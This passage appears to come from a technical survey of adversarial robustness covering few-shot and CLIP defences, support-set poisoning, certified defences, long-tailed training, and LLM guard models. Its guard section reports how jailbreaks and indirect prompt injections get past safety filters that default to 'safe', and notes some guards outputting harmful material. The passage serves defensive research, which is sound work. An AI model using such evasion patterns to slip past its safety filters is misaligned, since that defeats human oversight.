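| MAML | 32.8 | 18.0 | 33.5 | 23.1 |
| Prototypical network | 31.1 | 22.3 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| R2-D2 | 39.1 | 25.3 | 57.9 | 31.5 |
| MetaOptNet | 50.2 | 22.5 | 60.7 | 28.1 |

The standard test has five classes, so random guessing would score 20%, with or without an attack. Against that baseline, ordinary adversarial training gave new classes almost no protection. Adversarial querying did better on both measures, but its best learner still mislabelled more than two thirds of attacked queries. With a single example per class, the prototypical network scored 17.7% under attack, below the score for random guessing.

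Two other ways of using adversarial training did no better than adversarial querying. Using it only when MAML adapts to the new classes raised MAML's accuracy under attack from 0.03% to 1.55%. Attacking both the support and query images during training gave 22.6%, slightly less than attacking the queries alone.

### Few-shot hardening of CLIP

CLIP already has some knowledge of most classes, so a few attacked examples might be enough to harden it. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* with a method called FAP. It keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a small number of extra vectors, called prompts, which it inserts among the image patches and the words of each class sentence. The training loss has one term for classifying clean images correctly and another for keeping the class probabilities of an attacked image close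 to those of the clean one.

FAP takes little compute to train. Trained on 16 images per ImageNet class, it took 0.71 days on one graphics card and reached 25.1% accuracy on attacked images from other datasets. An earlier prompt method trained on all of ImageNet took 49.9 days and reached 25.2%.

Zhou and colleagues tested new classes more directly by splitting the classes in each of 11 datasets into two groups. They trained on 16 examples of each class in the base group and tested on both groups, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

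| Method | Base classes, clean | Base classes, attacked | New classes, clean | New classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 31.7 | 14.4 | 30.4 | 13.4 |
| AdvMaPLe | 60.4 | 30.7 | 46.2 | 20.3 |
| AdvVLP | 59.0 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| FAP | 70.5 | 38.1 | 49.6 | 21.9 |

On attacked images, FAP beat AdvVLP by 5.7 points for the classes it had trained on but by only 0.3 points for new ones. Raising the weight on the robustness term from the lowest value tested to the best one added 5.1 points on attacked images from the trained classes and 1.6 on those from new classes. Most of what FAP learned from its examples was therefore specific to the classes they came from. AdvVP's accuracy dropped little from trained to new classes, but only because it was low on both.

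Later work has found the same pattern and made some progress on it. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports that APT, another adversarial prompt method, declines sharply on new classes. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents ER-APT, which beat FAP on attacked images by 3.8 points for base classes and 4.4 for new ones.

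*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a far larger gain, with 54.9% accuracy on attacked images of new classes compared with FAP's 21.9%. It attributes FAP's drop to static prompts that overfit the base classes, and its own method instead updates the prompts while keeping predictions tied to CLIP's original text vectors. Such a large gain with no loss of clean accuracy calls for caution, because test-time defences for CLIP produced similar figures until the attacker took the defence into account. The result would be much more convincing if it held against an attack that computes its gradients through the prompt update.

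### Checking the support set for tampering

An operator who cannot stop someone from altering the support set might still detect it by checking how well the examples of a class agree with one another. Poisoned examples agree more than clean ones, so the warning sign is unusually high agreement. In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) attacked all five examples of a class with PGD at 12/255, then held out one example and asked the classifier to label it using the other four. A prototypical network on miniImageNet assigned the held-out image to its own class in 68% of cases when the set was clean and in 99.9% when it was poisoned.

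Their detector relies on this agreement being fragile. It passes the four remaining examples through a filter that keeps the visible content but disturbs fine perturbations, then compares the classifier's scores for the held-out image before and after filtering. If the scores change by more than a threshold, the detector flags the whole set. An earlier paper by the same group, *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020), suggests choosing the threshold from clean sets, for example so that 5% of them are falsely flagged.

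The best filter was an autoencoder that Tan and colleagues trained to reconstruct an image while preserving the vector the classifier computes from it. Across three learners and two datasets, its AUROC was at least 99.7% for PGD and 94.2% for a version of the C&W attack. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours worked nearly as well. Adding random noise worked for some learners but failed completely for others.

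The detector did worse when the attacker altered only one of the five examples, partly because the altered image may be the one held out, which the detector does not filter. Altering a single example also did less harm. The method needs at least two examples, one to hold out and one to compare it with, so it cannot run on a class with a single example, where poisoning is most powerful. Tan and colleagues tested only attacks aimed at the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter could add the detector's score to the loss and search for a perturbation that survives filtering.

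### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible attack of a given kind. Wang and colleagues built FCert, the first certified defence against poisoned few-shot support sets, by replacing the average with a trimmed average. For each class, FCert measures the distance from the query to every example, drops the K′ largest and K′ smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the lowest average.

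Suppose a query's distances to five zebra examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. FCert drops the smallest and largest, and the other three average 3. An attacker who can change one example raises this average most by moving the nearest example far away. The distances are then 2, 3, 4, 5 and something large, so the trimmed average becomes (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. Moving the example even further has no effect because FCert discards the largest distance, whereas an ordinary average would keep rising.

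Suppose also that the distances to five horse examples are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with a trimmed average of 8. An attacker who changes one of them can lower this average only as far as (6 + 7 + 8)/3 = 7. Changing one example in each class therefore can't change the label, because the zebra average is at most 4 and the horse average is at least 7. Dropping two distances at each end leaves only the middle one. Changing two examples per class could then raise the zebra distance to 5 and lower the horse distance to 6, but the label would still be zebra.

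The certificate applies to one query at a time, and the number of poisoned examples it tolerates depends on how clear the choice of label was. That number is always less than half of a class's examples, so it is at most two out of five, four out of ten or seven out of fifteen, and zero when a class has only one or two. Wang and colleagues prove that the limit for each query is tight, meaning that one more poisoned example lets some attack succeed or force a tie. The certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same even if it is wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of queries that are both correctly labelled and certified.

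In tests with two public image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, FCert's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of ordinary few-shot methods under one specific poisoning attack. FCert also ran at least as fast. But its proof assumes that the query is clean and that nobody has tampered with the encoder, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the query.

Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the paper, doubted that such poisoning is a realistic threat in many settings. Wang and colleagues accept that an attacker may have no access to a small support set from a trusted source. The threat is more plausible when users download their examples from the web, because a picture poisoned by feature collision still looks normal and correctly labeled.

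*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models such as CLIP that can also read the class name. Its method, LeFCert, adds a second term to each class's trimmed distance, which grows with the distance between the query and the class sentence and with the trimmed distance between the support examples and that sentence. An attacker who can alter only the support set cannot change the sentence. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent with five classes and ten examples each, where the attacker may place the poisoned examples in any class.

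| Dataset | Method | None poisoned | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 |
| CUB | FCert | 96 | 88 | 66 | 0 |
| CUB | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 |

Each figure is based on only 50 queries, but the gap persisted in a test with 500. With four poisoned examples, LeFCert certified 90% on CIFAR-FS and FCert certified 37%. Both methods drop to 0% with five poisoned examples because the attacker can put them all in one class, where they make up half the examples.

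The main results compare LeFCert only with other certified few-shot methods, not with plain zero-shot CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP uses no support examples, so poisoning them cannot change its answers, and it might do very well at choosing among five everyday classes. It is therefore unclear how much of LeFCert's advantage comes from its use of the examples and how much from the class names alone.

Two variants of LeFCert assume a weaker attacker. LeFCert-C assumes the attacker must use one poisoned support set for all queries, whereas the basic proof allows a new one for each. With four poisoned examples on tieredImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 71% to 85%. LeFCert-LD limits the overall change to each poisoned image to 0.1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Its certified accuracy on the same dataset is 48% even with seven poisoned examples. If colour values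 run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255 would produce an overall change about 15 times as large as this limit. LeFCert-LD took about an hour to process 50 queries, compared with 5.5 seconds for basic LeFCert.

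## What happens when a text classifier meets an attack of a kind it has no examples of?

A text classifier usually labels an unfamiliar kind of attack "safe". The classifiers that protect chatbots mostly work from a list of forbidden categories and answer "safe" for anything that matches none of them. The measured drops in detection are large but uneven. One detector caught 71% of harmful requests from a new collection when its training data included a similar collection, and 45% when it included none. The most accurate of ten filters tested in 2025 caught roughly 91% of harmful prompts from public collections and 30% of newly written ones. Developers can repair a filter quickly once someone has noticed a first example of the attack. In a 2024 experiment, one example of each attack type was enough to cut the success of further attacks of that type by 99.6%.

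### How a filter applies a written policy

An attacker can write a harmful message from scratch, without the limits on pixel changes that apply to image attacks. The usual defence is a guard model, a language model that labels the text going into or coming out of a chatbot. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's version, which many later guards resemble. The model's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, each with a description of what is and isn't allowed, followed by the conversation. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the numbers of the violated categories. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score, so an operator can set the score at which the filter blocks a text.

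An operator can replace the guard's categories because they are part of its input. If the operator supplies only names and descriptions of the new categories, the guard is a zero-shot classifier. Adding two to four examples per category makes it a few-shot classifier. Older moderation tools cannot take new categories as input, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even many guards built on language models need retraining or relabelled data to handle a new category.

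OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads whatever policy the operator supplies and reasons through it before answering. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies at once, in which an answer counted only if it was right under every policy. The 120b model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model working directly from the policy.

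### The default label

If a filter's labels are all topics, a language model tends to give text that fits none of them the nearest label. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested this with 1,000 customer messages to a bank and 77 possible intents. GPT-4 chose the right intent 69% of the time. When the researchers deleted the right intent from the list, GPT-4 recognised that nothing fitted in about 3% of cases, averaged over three ways of asking. Listing "none of them" as an option did not help, and GPT-4 was then correct 1.8% of the time. Some of the 77 intents are probably similar, which makes the task hard, and newer models may do better. On an easier reading test with four options, GPT-4 chose "none of them" correctly 80% of the time, and people did so 96% of the time.

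Guard models have a different default because their lists contain only harms, and "safe" covers everything else. Inan and colleagues trained for this by removing the violated category from the list in some harmful examples and changing the correct answer to "safe", so that an operator who wants to allow, say, talk of weapons can drop that category. This also teaches the model to label harm missing from the list as "safe". "Safe" was also the most common label in the data, with 7,228 of 13,997 prompts, while self-harm had 89. The only category meant to catch unlisted harms is a broad one for planning crimes that no other category covers.

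OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* sets the same default. Its sample output for text that breaks no rule is a violation score of 0 and a category of "null". The filter lets such text through, so "null" here does not mean "no decision". The guide advises sending ambiguous cases to human review. It also suggests running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the relevant text to the slower model. If those classifiers miss a new kind of attack, it could pass as safe without the slower model ever applying the policy to it.

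The default can matter more than accuracy on the listed categories. Let u be the share of harmful messages that are of an unlisted kind, a the share of listed harms that the filter catches, and d the share of unlisted harms that it catches. Then

share caught = (1 − u) · a + u · d

Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful messages are of a new kind. A filter that catches 99% of listed harms and passes everything else stops 792 messages. A filter that catches only 90% of listed harms but holds half of the unfamiliar ones for review stops 820. The gap is small, but attackers control u, the share of harmful messages that are of a new kind. Once they learn what gets through, they send mostly that. At u = 1, the first filter stops nothing and the second stops half.

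Developers still have a good reason to prefer "safe". If the second filter also receives 100,000 harmless messages and 2% of them are unfamiliar, it holds 1,000 of those 2,000 for review, which is more than the number of harmful messages it stops.

### Does the verdict depend on the list?

Some guards follow their list only loosely, which makes the default hard to predict. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guards that apply custom rules, tested three set-ups by deleting rules from the policy. With no rules, the models mostly answered "safe", and their F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms, fell below 6%. Deleting only the rule that a text violated also made "safe" the right answer, and the verdict changed to match in 64% of cases for a small general model, 82% for the same model with step-by-step reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard, a guard specialised for this work. A model that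 still has other rules may apply a similar one to the text, much as GPT-4 did with the bank messages.

LPG's own guard did worse on a stricter version of the test. When *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same behaviour and changed nothing else, the guard's verdict flipped in only 7.1% of cases. Shuffling the rules left 92.5% of its verdicts unchanged, so the guard was not just erratic.

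A guard like this cannot reliably apply a rule that departs from what it learned in training. This reliance on training may help it catch unlisted harms that resemble those in its training data, but not harms that resemble neither the rules nor the training data.

### New categories of harm

Llama Guard's first tests on other organisations' categories look reassuring. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a filter that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts labelled with its own categories, 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot. Much of the drop on ToxicChat reflects the dataset, since OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.588 there. Scores also depend on how common harmful text is in each dataset.

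These tests provide little evidence about new harms, because OpenAI's categories, such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, largely overlap with Llama Guard's. On OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original list, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with examples added. Naming the new categories raised the score by 0.01, so Llama Guard had already learned most of what it needed, as CLIP can for formally unseen classes.

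*PolicyMem* (2026) has a stricter design and still reports strong results. Its developers trained a guard on four sets of safety categories, removed all the stored rules belonging to a fifth, tested on that fifth set, and repeated this for all five. Harmful texts were still much closer to the remaining rules than harmless ones were. However, different organisations' sets often name the same harms, so leaving out one set may not leave out any harm. The test also used a score with no threshold, so it does not show what the filter would have done by default.

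Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, removed whole kinds of attack from a detector's training data. The detector was a linear classifier that used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to label text malicious or benign. The data, 105,000 texts from 18 public collections, included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety training) and indirect prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material such as an email, for an AI system to follow).

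The detector's AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test, which holds back a random part of each collection. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin trained the detector on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. Three other language models lost between 8 and 16.5 points in the same comparison. Fomin then removed every collection of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of texts that the detector labelled correctly.

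| Kind of text tested | Other collections of that kind in training | None of that kind in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless text | 94.2 | 90.5 |

For harmful requests, removing the whole kind from the training data almost doubled the share that the detector classified as benign, from 29% to 55%. For jailbreaks and injections it made almost no difference, which means that examples of jailbreaks from one source hardly helped the detector recognise jailbreaks from another. Fomin found a likely reason: a classifier could use the activations to identify which collection a text came from 89% to 97% of the time, so a detector can score well by recognising the style of a collection. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the collections, left the gap almost unchanged.

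Fomin also tried giving each text the label of the nearer prototype, malicious or benign, and accuracy over all collections fell from 81.8% to 76.0%.

### New types of attack

A filter that reliably detects direct requests for harmful content may still miss the same harm in an unfamiliar form. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect injections, with a 3% false alarm rate on harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which detects signs of manipulation rather than harmful subjects, caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 36.7% of the direct requests.

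In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young calls it the best at generalising.

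Those figures combine performance on harmful and harmless prompts, and 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that answers "safe" too readily will therefore score better on the public set than on the new one, even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both. We can roughly separate the two kinds of performance using the published totals if we assume that each guard treated harmless prompts the same way in both sets. The figures are percentages.

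| Guard | Harmless prompts passed | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92 | 84 | 38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88 | 83 | 44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 66 | 50 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97 | 22 | 19 |

The three strongest guards lost about half or more of their detection rate on new prompts. Llama Guard 3 lost almost nothing because it had caught only 22% of the harmful public prompts. Most of those were jailbreaks, and the 22% is in line with the 28.9% that Fomin measured. Granite Guardian 3.2 held steady, but it scored low on both old and new attacks and also blocked a third of harmless prompts.

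Overall accuracy hides the default in the same way. A community-made version of Llama Guard caught 4.5% of the harmful prompts in Young's test and had an overall accuracy of 38%. A filter that labelled every prompt "safe" would have scored 35%.

Young wrote the new prompts, there are only 145 of them, and the cause of the drop is uncertain. The guards may have been trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder because they mostly avoid openly harmful wording. Two guards also failed in a way that no default label would fix. In 11% to 14% of their responses, they answered the prompt instead of labelling it, sometimes including the harmful material it asked for.

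Attacks can also make a guard mislabel texts that it labels correctly in their plain form. *Poly-Guard* (2025) started with texts that five guards all recognised as unsafe, then applied attacks to those texts. On average, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian and 19.8% of the time against WildGuard. This ranking reverses the one Young drew from the drops, so how well a guard seems to generalise depends heavily on which unfamiliar attacks the tester picks.

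General language models were for a while better filters than specialised products. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models such as GPT-4 whether a prompt was harmful, and this beat all five specialised products in their main comparison. Two of the five, built to spot known attack patterns, caught 0% of direct harmful prompts in several categories. The general models also had gaps. GPT-4 caught every prompt about weapons of mass destruction but only 30% of those in the expert advice category, where Llama Guard 4 caught 47%. Without a written policy, what counts as safe depends on what the model has learned to treat as harmful.

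By June 2026, the specialised filters had caught up with general models on familiar kinds of harmful text. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, and the best of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of plainly harmful texts in 11 standard categories, with the specialised ones about five times faster. On jailbreaks, general models still had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. The study left out borderline texts, so the 93% to 96% covers only clear cases in known categories.

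### Updating a filter from a few examples

Since filters miss what is new, some researchers put their effort into shortening the time during which an attack counts as new. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six types of jailbreak and three chatbots, each protected by Llama Guard 2:

1. Show the defence a few successful attacks of each type, in the hardest case only one.
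2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each type, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Update the defence with the variants and with harmless questions from real users.
4. Test it on further attacks of the same six types, on altered versions of them that it has not met, and on other harmless questions.

Of the five ways of updating the guard that were compared, further training worked best. With one example per type, it cut the success rate of same-type attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over the chatbots. Much of the improvement came from the variants. Without them, attacks of both sorts together still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per type. Text-matching rules that a language model wrote from the examples also did well on same-type attacks but much worse on altered ones. A true few-shot classifier, which placed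 the five most similar known attacks in the guard's input, handled altered versions better than the matching rules did but not as well as further training.

The updated guard refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. Peng, Michael and colleagues note that this may be partly because the guard had trained on questions from the same source as the test questions.

This result seems to conflict with Fomin's, in which whole collections of jailbreaks barely helped against another collection. The most likely explanation is that Peng, Michael and colleagues tested on attacks that resembled the observed ones. They generated both with the same software and designed the altered versions themselves, whereas Fomin's collections came from unrelated sources. One example may be enough against an attacker who reuses a method, but may help much less against one who arrives at a similar idea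 independently.

Smaller experiments with examples and policies found more modest gains. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge texts for indirect prompt injection. It caught 11% of injections when the instructions were general, 23.5% when they named the attack type and 46% when they included three examples. A differently worded instruction caught 93%, but it flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so it had mostly changed the model's default answer from "safe" to "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026) added written policies to a guard's training. The guard's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same domain as those policies and barely changed on two other tests.

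The Rapid Response experiment also never tested an attack type of which the defence had no example. Until someone notices the first attack of a new type, the original filter is the only protection. Peng, Michael and colleagues assume that a later check can recognise successful attacks, and say that the approach suits cases where a single failure does little harm. They did not test attackers who know how the filter updates itself and might deliberately supply some of the examples, which would bring back the problem of poisoned examples.

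*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) is meant to detect new kinds of attack automatically. It measures how far each prompt is from known prompts and updates itself only when the distance is unusually large. An attack within the usual distance triggers no update, however often it succeeds.

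## Does extra weight on rare classes in training make a model harder to attack?

Extra weight on rare classes makes images of those classes harder to attack and images of common classes easier to attack. In one comparison on ten classes, a network trained adversarially without rebalancing correctly classified about 82% of attacked images from the two most common classes and 11% of those from the eight rarest. With the best rebalancing method, the figures were 67% and 32%, and overall accuracy under attack also rose. However, balanced softmax, the standard remedy, adds only two to six percentage points to overall accuracy under attack, and some larger gains in this literature disappear under a stronger attack. None of the five papers discussed here reports how many attacked images the model assigns to a rare class.

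### Why a rare class has a thin margin

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10-LT, a deliberately unbalanced version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Researchers typically keep all 5,000 training images of the first class, airplanes, and make each later class smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, down to 100 images of trucks. The ratio between the largest and the smallest class, here 50, is the imbalance ratio. The test set usually has equal numbers of every class.

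Suppose a training set has 5,000 horses and 50 zebras. When a picture is too unclear to tell which animal it shows, "horse" is right 99% of the time, so the network learns to answer "horse". This puts the border between the two classes closer to the zebras, and an attacker needs only a small change to a zebra image to get it classified as a horse. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes two further causes. The weights in the network's last layer tend to be smaller for rare classes, which lowers their scores. A few dozen examples also cover a class poorly, so new images of it can land far from the ones the network learned. The same bias protects common classes, which resisted attack better after unbalanced training than after balanced training.

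Adversarial training can make the bias worse. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, prove this for a simple case with two classes. Each input is a list of n numbers that scatter with a spread of 1 around +η for the common (head) class and −η for the rare (tail) class, and the head class is r times as common. The best classifier adds up the numbers, scales the sum by 1/√n, adds a bias b, and answers "head" if the result is positive. The bias is

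b = ln r / (2√n · η) after ordinary training

b = ln r / (2√n · (η − ε)) after adversarial training

An attack can shift every number in an input by ε towards the other class, so adversarial training has to separate classes whose centres are effectively closer together. Each input then carries less evidence about its class, and the best classifier relies more on which class is common. The table gives the calculated percentage of inputs labelled correctly for the values in the paper's illustration (n = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5), with a head class five times as common as the other.

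| Training | Head, clean | Head, attacked | Tail, clean | Tail, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, either method | 92 | 76 | 92 | 76 |
| Five to one, ordinary | 98 | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| Five to one, adversarial | 99 | 97 | 61 | 33 |

The model leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training, which is that a real network learns to rely on features that a small perturbation can't alter. In the model, both methods give every number the same weight, so adversarial training can change only the bias. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-LT, ordinary training gave 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 62.3% and 28.2%.

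Cho and colleagues found the predicted effect on real images, but at the small budget of 2/255, where the ordinary network correctly labelled more attacked images of trucks, the rarest class, than the adversarially trained one did. At 8/255 neither method helps that class much. The adversarially trained network correctly labelled 12.7% of clean trucks and 1.0% of attacked ones.

### Balanced softmax

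The main remedy changes the scores during training only. Softmax is the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, and balanced softmax adds the logarithm of each class's example count to its score first:

p(y) = exp(z_y + ln n_y) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ + ln nᵢ)

Here z is the network's own score and n is the number of training examples in each class. With 5,000 horses and 50 zebras, the formula adds 8.5 to the horse score and 3.9 to the zebra score, a difference of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the network scores a zebra photograph equally for both classes, the formula gives "zebra" a probability of only 1 in 101. This makes the loss large, so training raises the zebra score. The network's zebra score must exceed its horse score by 4.6 for the probability of "zebra" to reach 50%.

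The bonuses are removed at test time but the lead remains, so a zebra photograph that counted as a tie in training now gets "zebra" with 99% probability. Horse photographs are worse off, because one could trail by 4.6 in training and still count as a tie.

Training normally and subtracting ln n from each class's score afterwards can give nearly the same result. This works like the calibration offset γ, but with a separate amount for each class. Wu and colleagues compared both versions with older ways of favouring rare classes, all combined with adversarial training. The figures are overall accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10-LT with an attack budget of 8/255.

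| Change to adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| Show images of rare classes more often | 58.6 | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Give their errors a larger weight | 64.3 | 34.5 | 29.0 |
| Balanced softmax | 74.5 | 32.5 | 30.6 |
| Subtract ln n at test time | 74.3 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| Rescale the last layer's weights by class count | 73.8 | 39.1 | 28.2 |

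Simply giving rare classes more weight in training did little to help. Repeating their images lowered every accuracy figure, and weighting their errors more heavily added less than a point under AutoAttack.

Balanced softmax raised accuracy by 12 points on clean images but by only 2.4 points under AutoAttack. Of the images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, 45% stayed correct without balanced softmax and 41% with it. The network became more accurate, but its correct answers became slightly easier to overturn. The share of correct answers that survived also fell in later tests, though accuracy under AutoAttack rose by as much as six points in some of them.

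### Gains that vanish under a stronger attack

The last row of the table contains Wu and colleagues' warning. Rescaling the last layer seemed to add almost ten points of robust accuracy under PGD, but the gain under AutoAttack was less than 0.1 points.

Changing the scale of a model's scores can weaken a PGD attack. When the scores become very large, the gradient vanishes, as Croce and Hein had found. When they become very small, softmax gives every class about the same probability, and the gradient points from the correct class towards the average of all classes, regardless of the image. Every step repeats that direction, so a 20-step attack does little more than a single step. Several methods for unbalanced data work by changing the scale of the scores, so this field is especially prone to the problem.

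Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, combines balanced softmax with three other components, including a last layer that uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) added the components to adversarial training one at a time in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*. The cosine layer raised accuracy under PGD from 31.9% to 34.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 29.5% to 28.4%. The full method scored 29.5% under AutoAttack, the same as balanced softmax alone, and took nearly twice as long to train.

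Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. RoBal seemed to avoid this, but Yue and colleagues found that its published code cut the learning rate so sharply after epoch 60 that the network almost stopped learning. With the schedule described in the paper, the decline appeared. Results in this field therefore depend on whether a paper reports accuracy from the best point in training or the last one.

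### Later methods

Yue and colleagues then tried data augmentation, training on randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of each image. Earlier work on balanced data had found that augmentation limits robust overfitting but does not by itself improve robustness. On CIFAR-10-LT it did both, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 34.2% at the best point in training and from 27.0% to 33.4% at the end.

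Variety in the training images seems to help. Of 14 kinds of alteration, only one improved robustness when used alone, but adding three of the harmful ones to the other 11 raised accuracy from 32.1% to 34.2%. Yue and colleagues report larger gains on rare classes, even though augmentation gives those classes no preference. This fits the idea that a class with 100 images lacks variety most.

Cho and colleagues adversarially trained a teacher network on a balanced dataset, made by repeating rare images and dropping common ones. They then trained the main network on all the data with balanced softmax, plus a term that pulls its output on each attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean one. On trucks, the rarest class, accuracy under PGD was 36.9%, compared with 22.0% for balanced softmax and 1.0% for plain adversarial training. Overall accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.3%, only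 two points higher than with balanced softmax.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 20.3 points over RoBal on the rarest class, but that figure compares the networks at the end of training, when RoBal had overfitted. With each method at its best point in training, the lead over RoBal was 3.8 points. Both figures come from PGD attacks, which overstate RoBal's robustness, so the true lead may be larger.

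Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, object to using example counts at all to decide which classes need extra weight. Cats are the fourth most common class in CIFAR-10-LT, yet they are among the hardest to defend. TAET trains normally for 40 epochs, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that counts each class equally and adds weight to whichever classes currently do worst. With an imbalance ratio of 10, its accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged across classes, was 30.6%, compared with 25.3% for balanced softmax.

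That lead is less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested every network at the end of training and ran balanced softmax without augmentation, the conditions in which balanced softmax overfits most. Their 100-step C&W attack left TAET at 57.6% accuracy, while the one-step FGSM attack left it at 39.6%, so the C&W attack must have malfunctioned. The per-class percentages are also consistent with a test set as unbalanced as the training set, with 278 dogs and 100 trucks. If so, TAET's lead on attacked trucks, 27% to 19%, would amount to eight pictures. On a real collection of skin-lesion images, its lead under AutoAttack was 0.7 points.

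### Larger perturbations for rarer classes

RobustLT, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Taming the Long Tail*, changes the attack used in training. If the network must label a zebra correctly anywhere within a wide zone around it, and a horse only within a narrow one, the border moves away from the zebras. The training budget for class y is

ε_y = (1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(ln K_y) / m

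where K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and m is the average of √(ln K) over all training images, which keeps the average budget at ε. With α = 0.3, the value for CIFAR-10-LT, and an average of 8/255, airplanes train at about 5.6/255 and trucks at about 12.9/255. RobustLT also raises the budgets gradually from zero over most of the training, so that the attacked images change less abruptly from one round to the next.

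The theory behind this again covers two classes. It proves that suitable budgets can bring the border back to the middle if the classes are far enough apart, given how imbalanced they are. In the two-number example above, no pair of budgets would fully restore the balance. Zhang and colleagues say the exact formula depends on their simplified setting, and the main lesson is that rarer classes need larger perturbations.

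Zhang and colleagues' experiments give the most direct comparison of the methods. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with an imbalance ratio of 100 (5,000 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest). The last two columns are the figures they report, and the first is calculated from them.

| Method | Two most common classes | Eight rarest classes | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
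| Adversarial training | 82 | 10.9 | 25.2 |
| RoBal | 71 | 18.5 | 29.0 |
| TAET | 58 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Balanced softmax with augmentation | 69 | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| The same with RobustLT | 67 | 32.3 | 39.3 |

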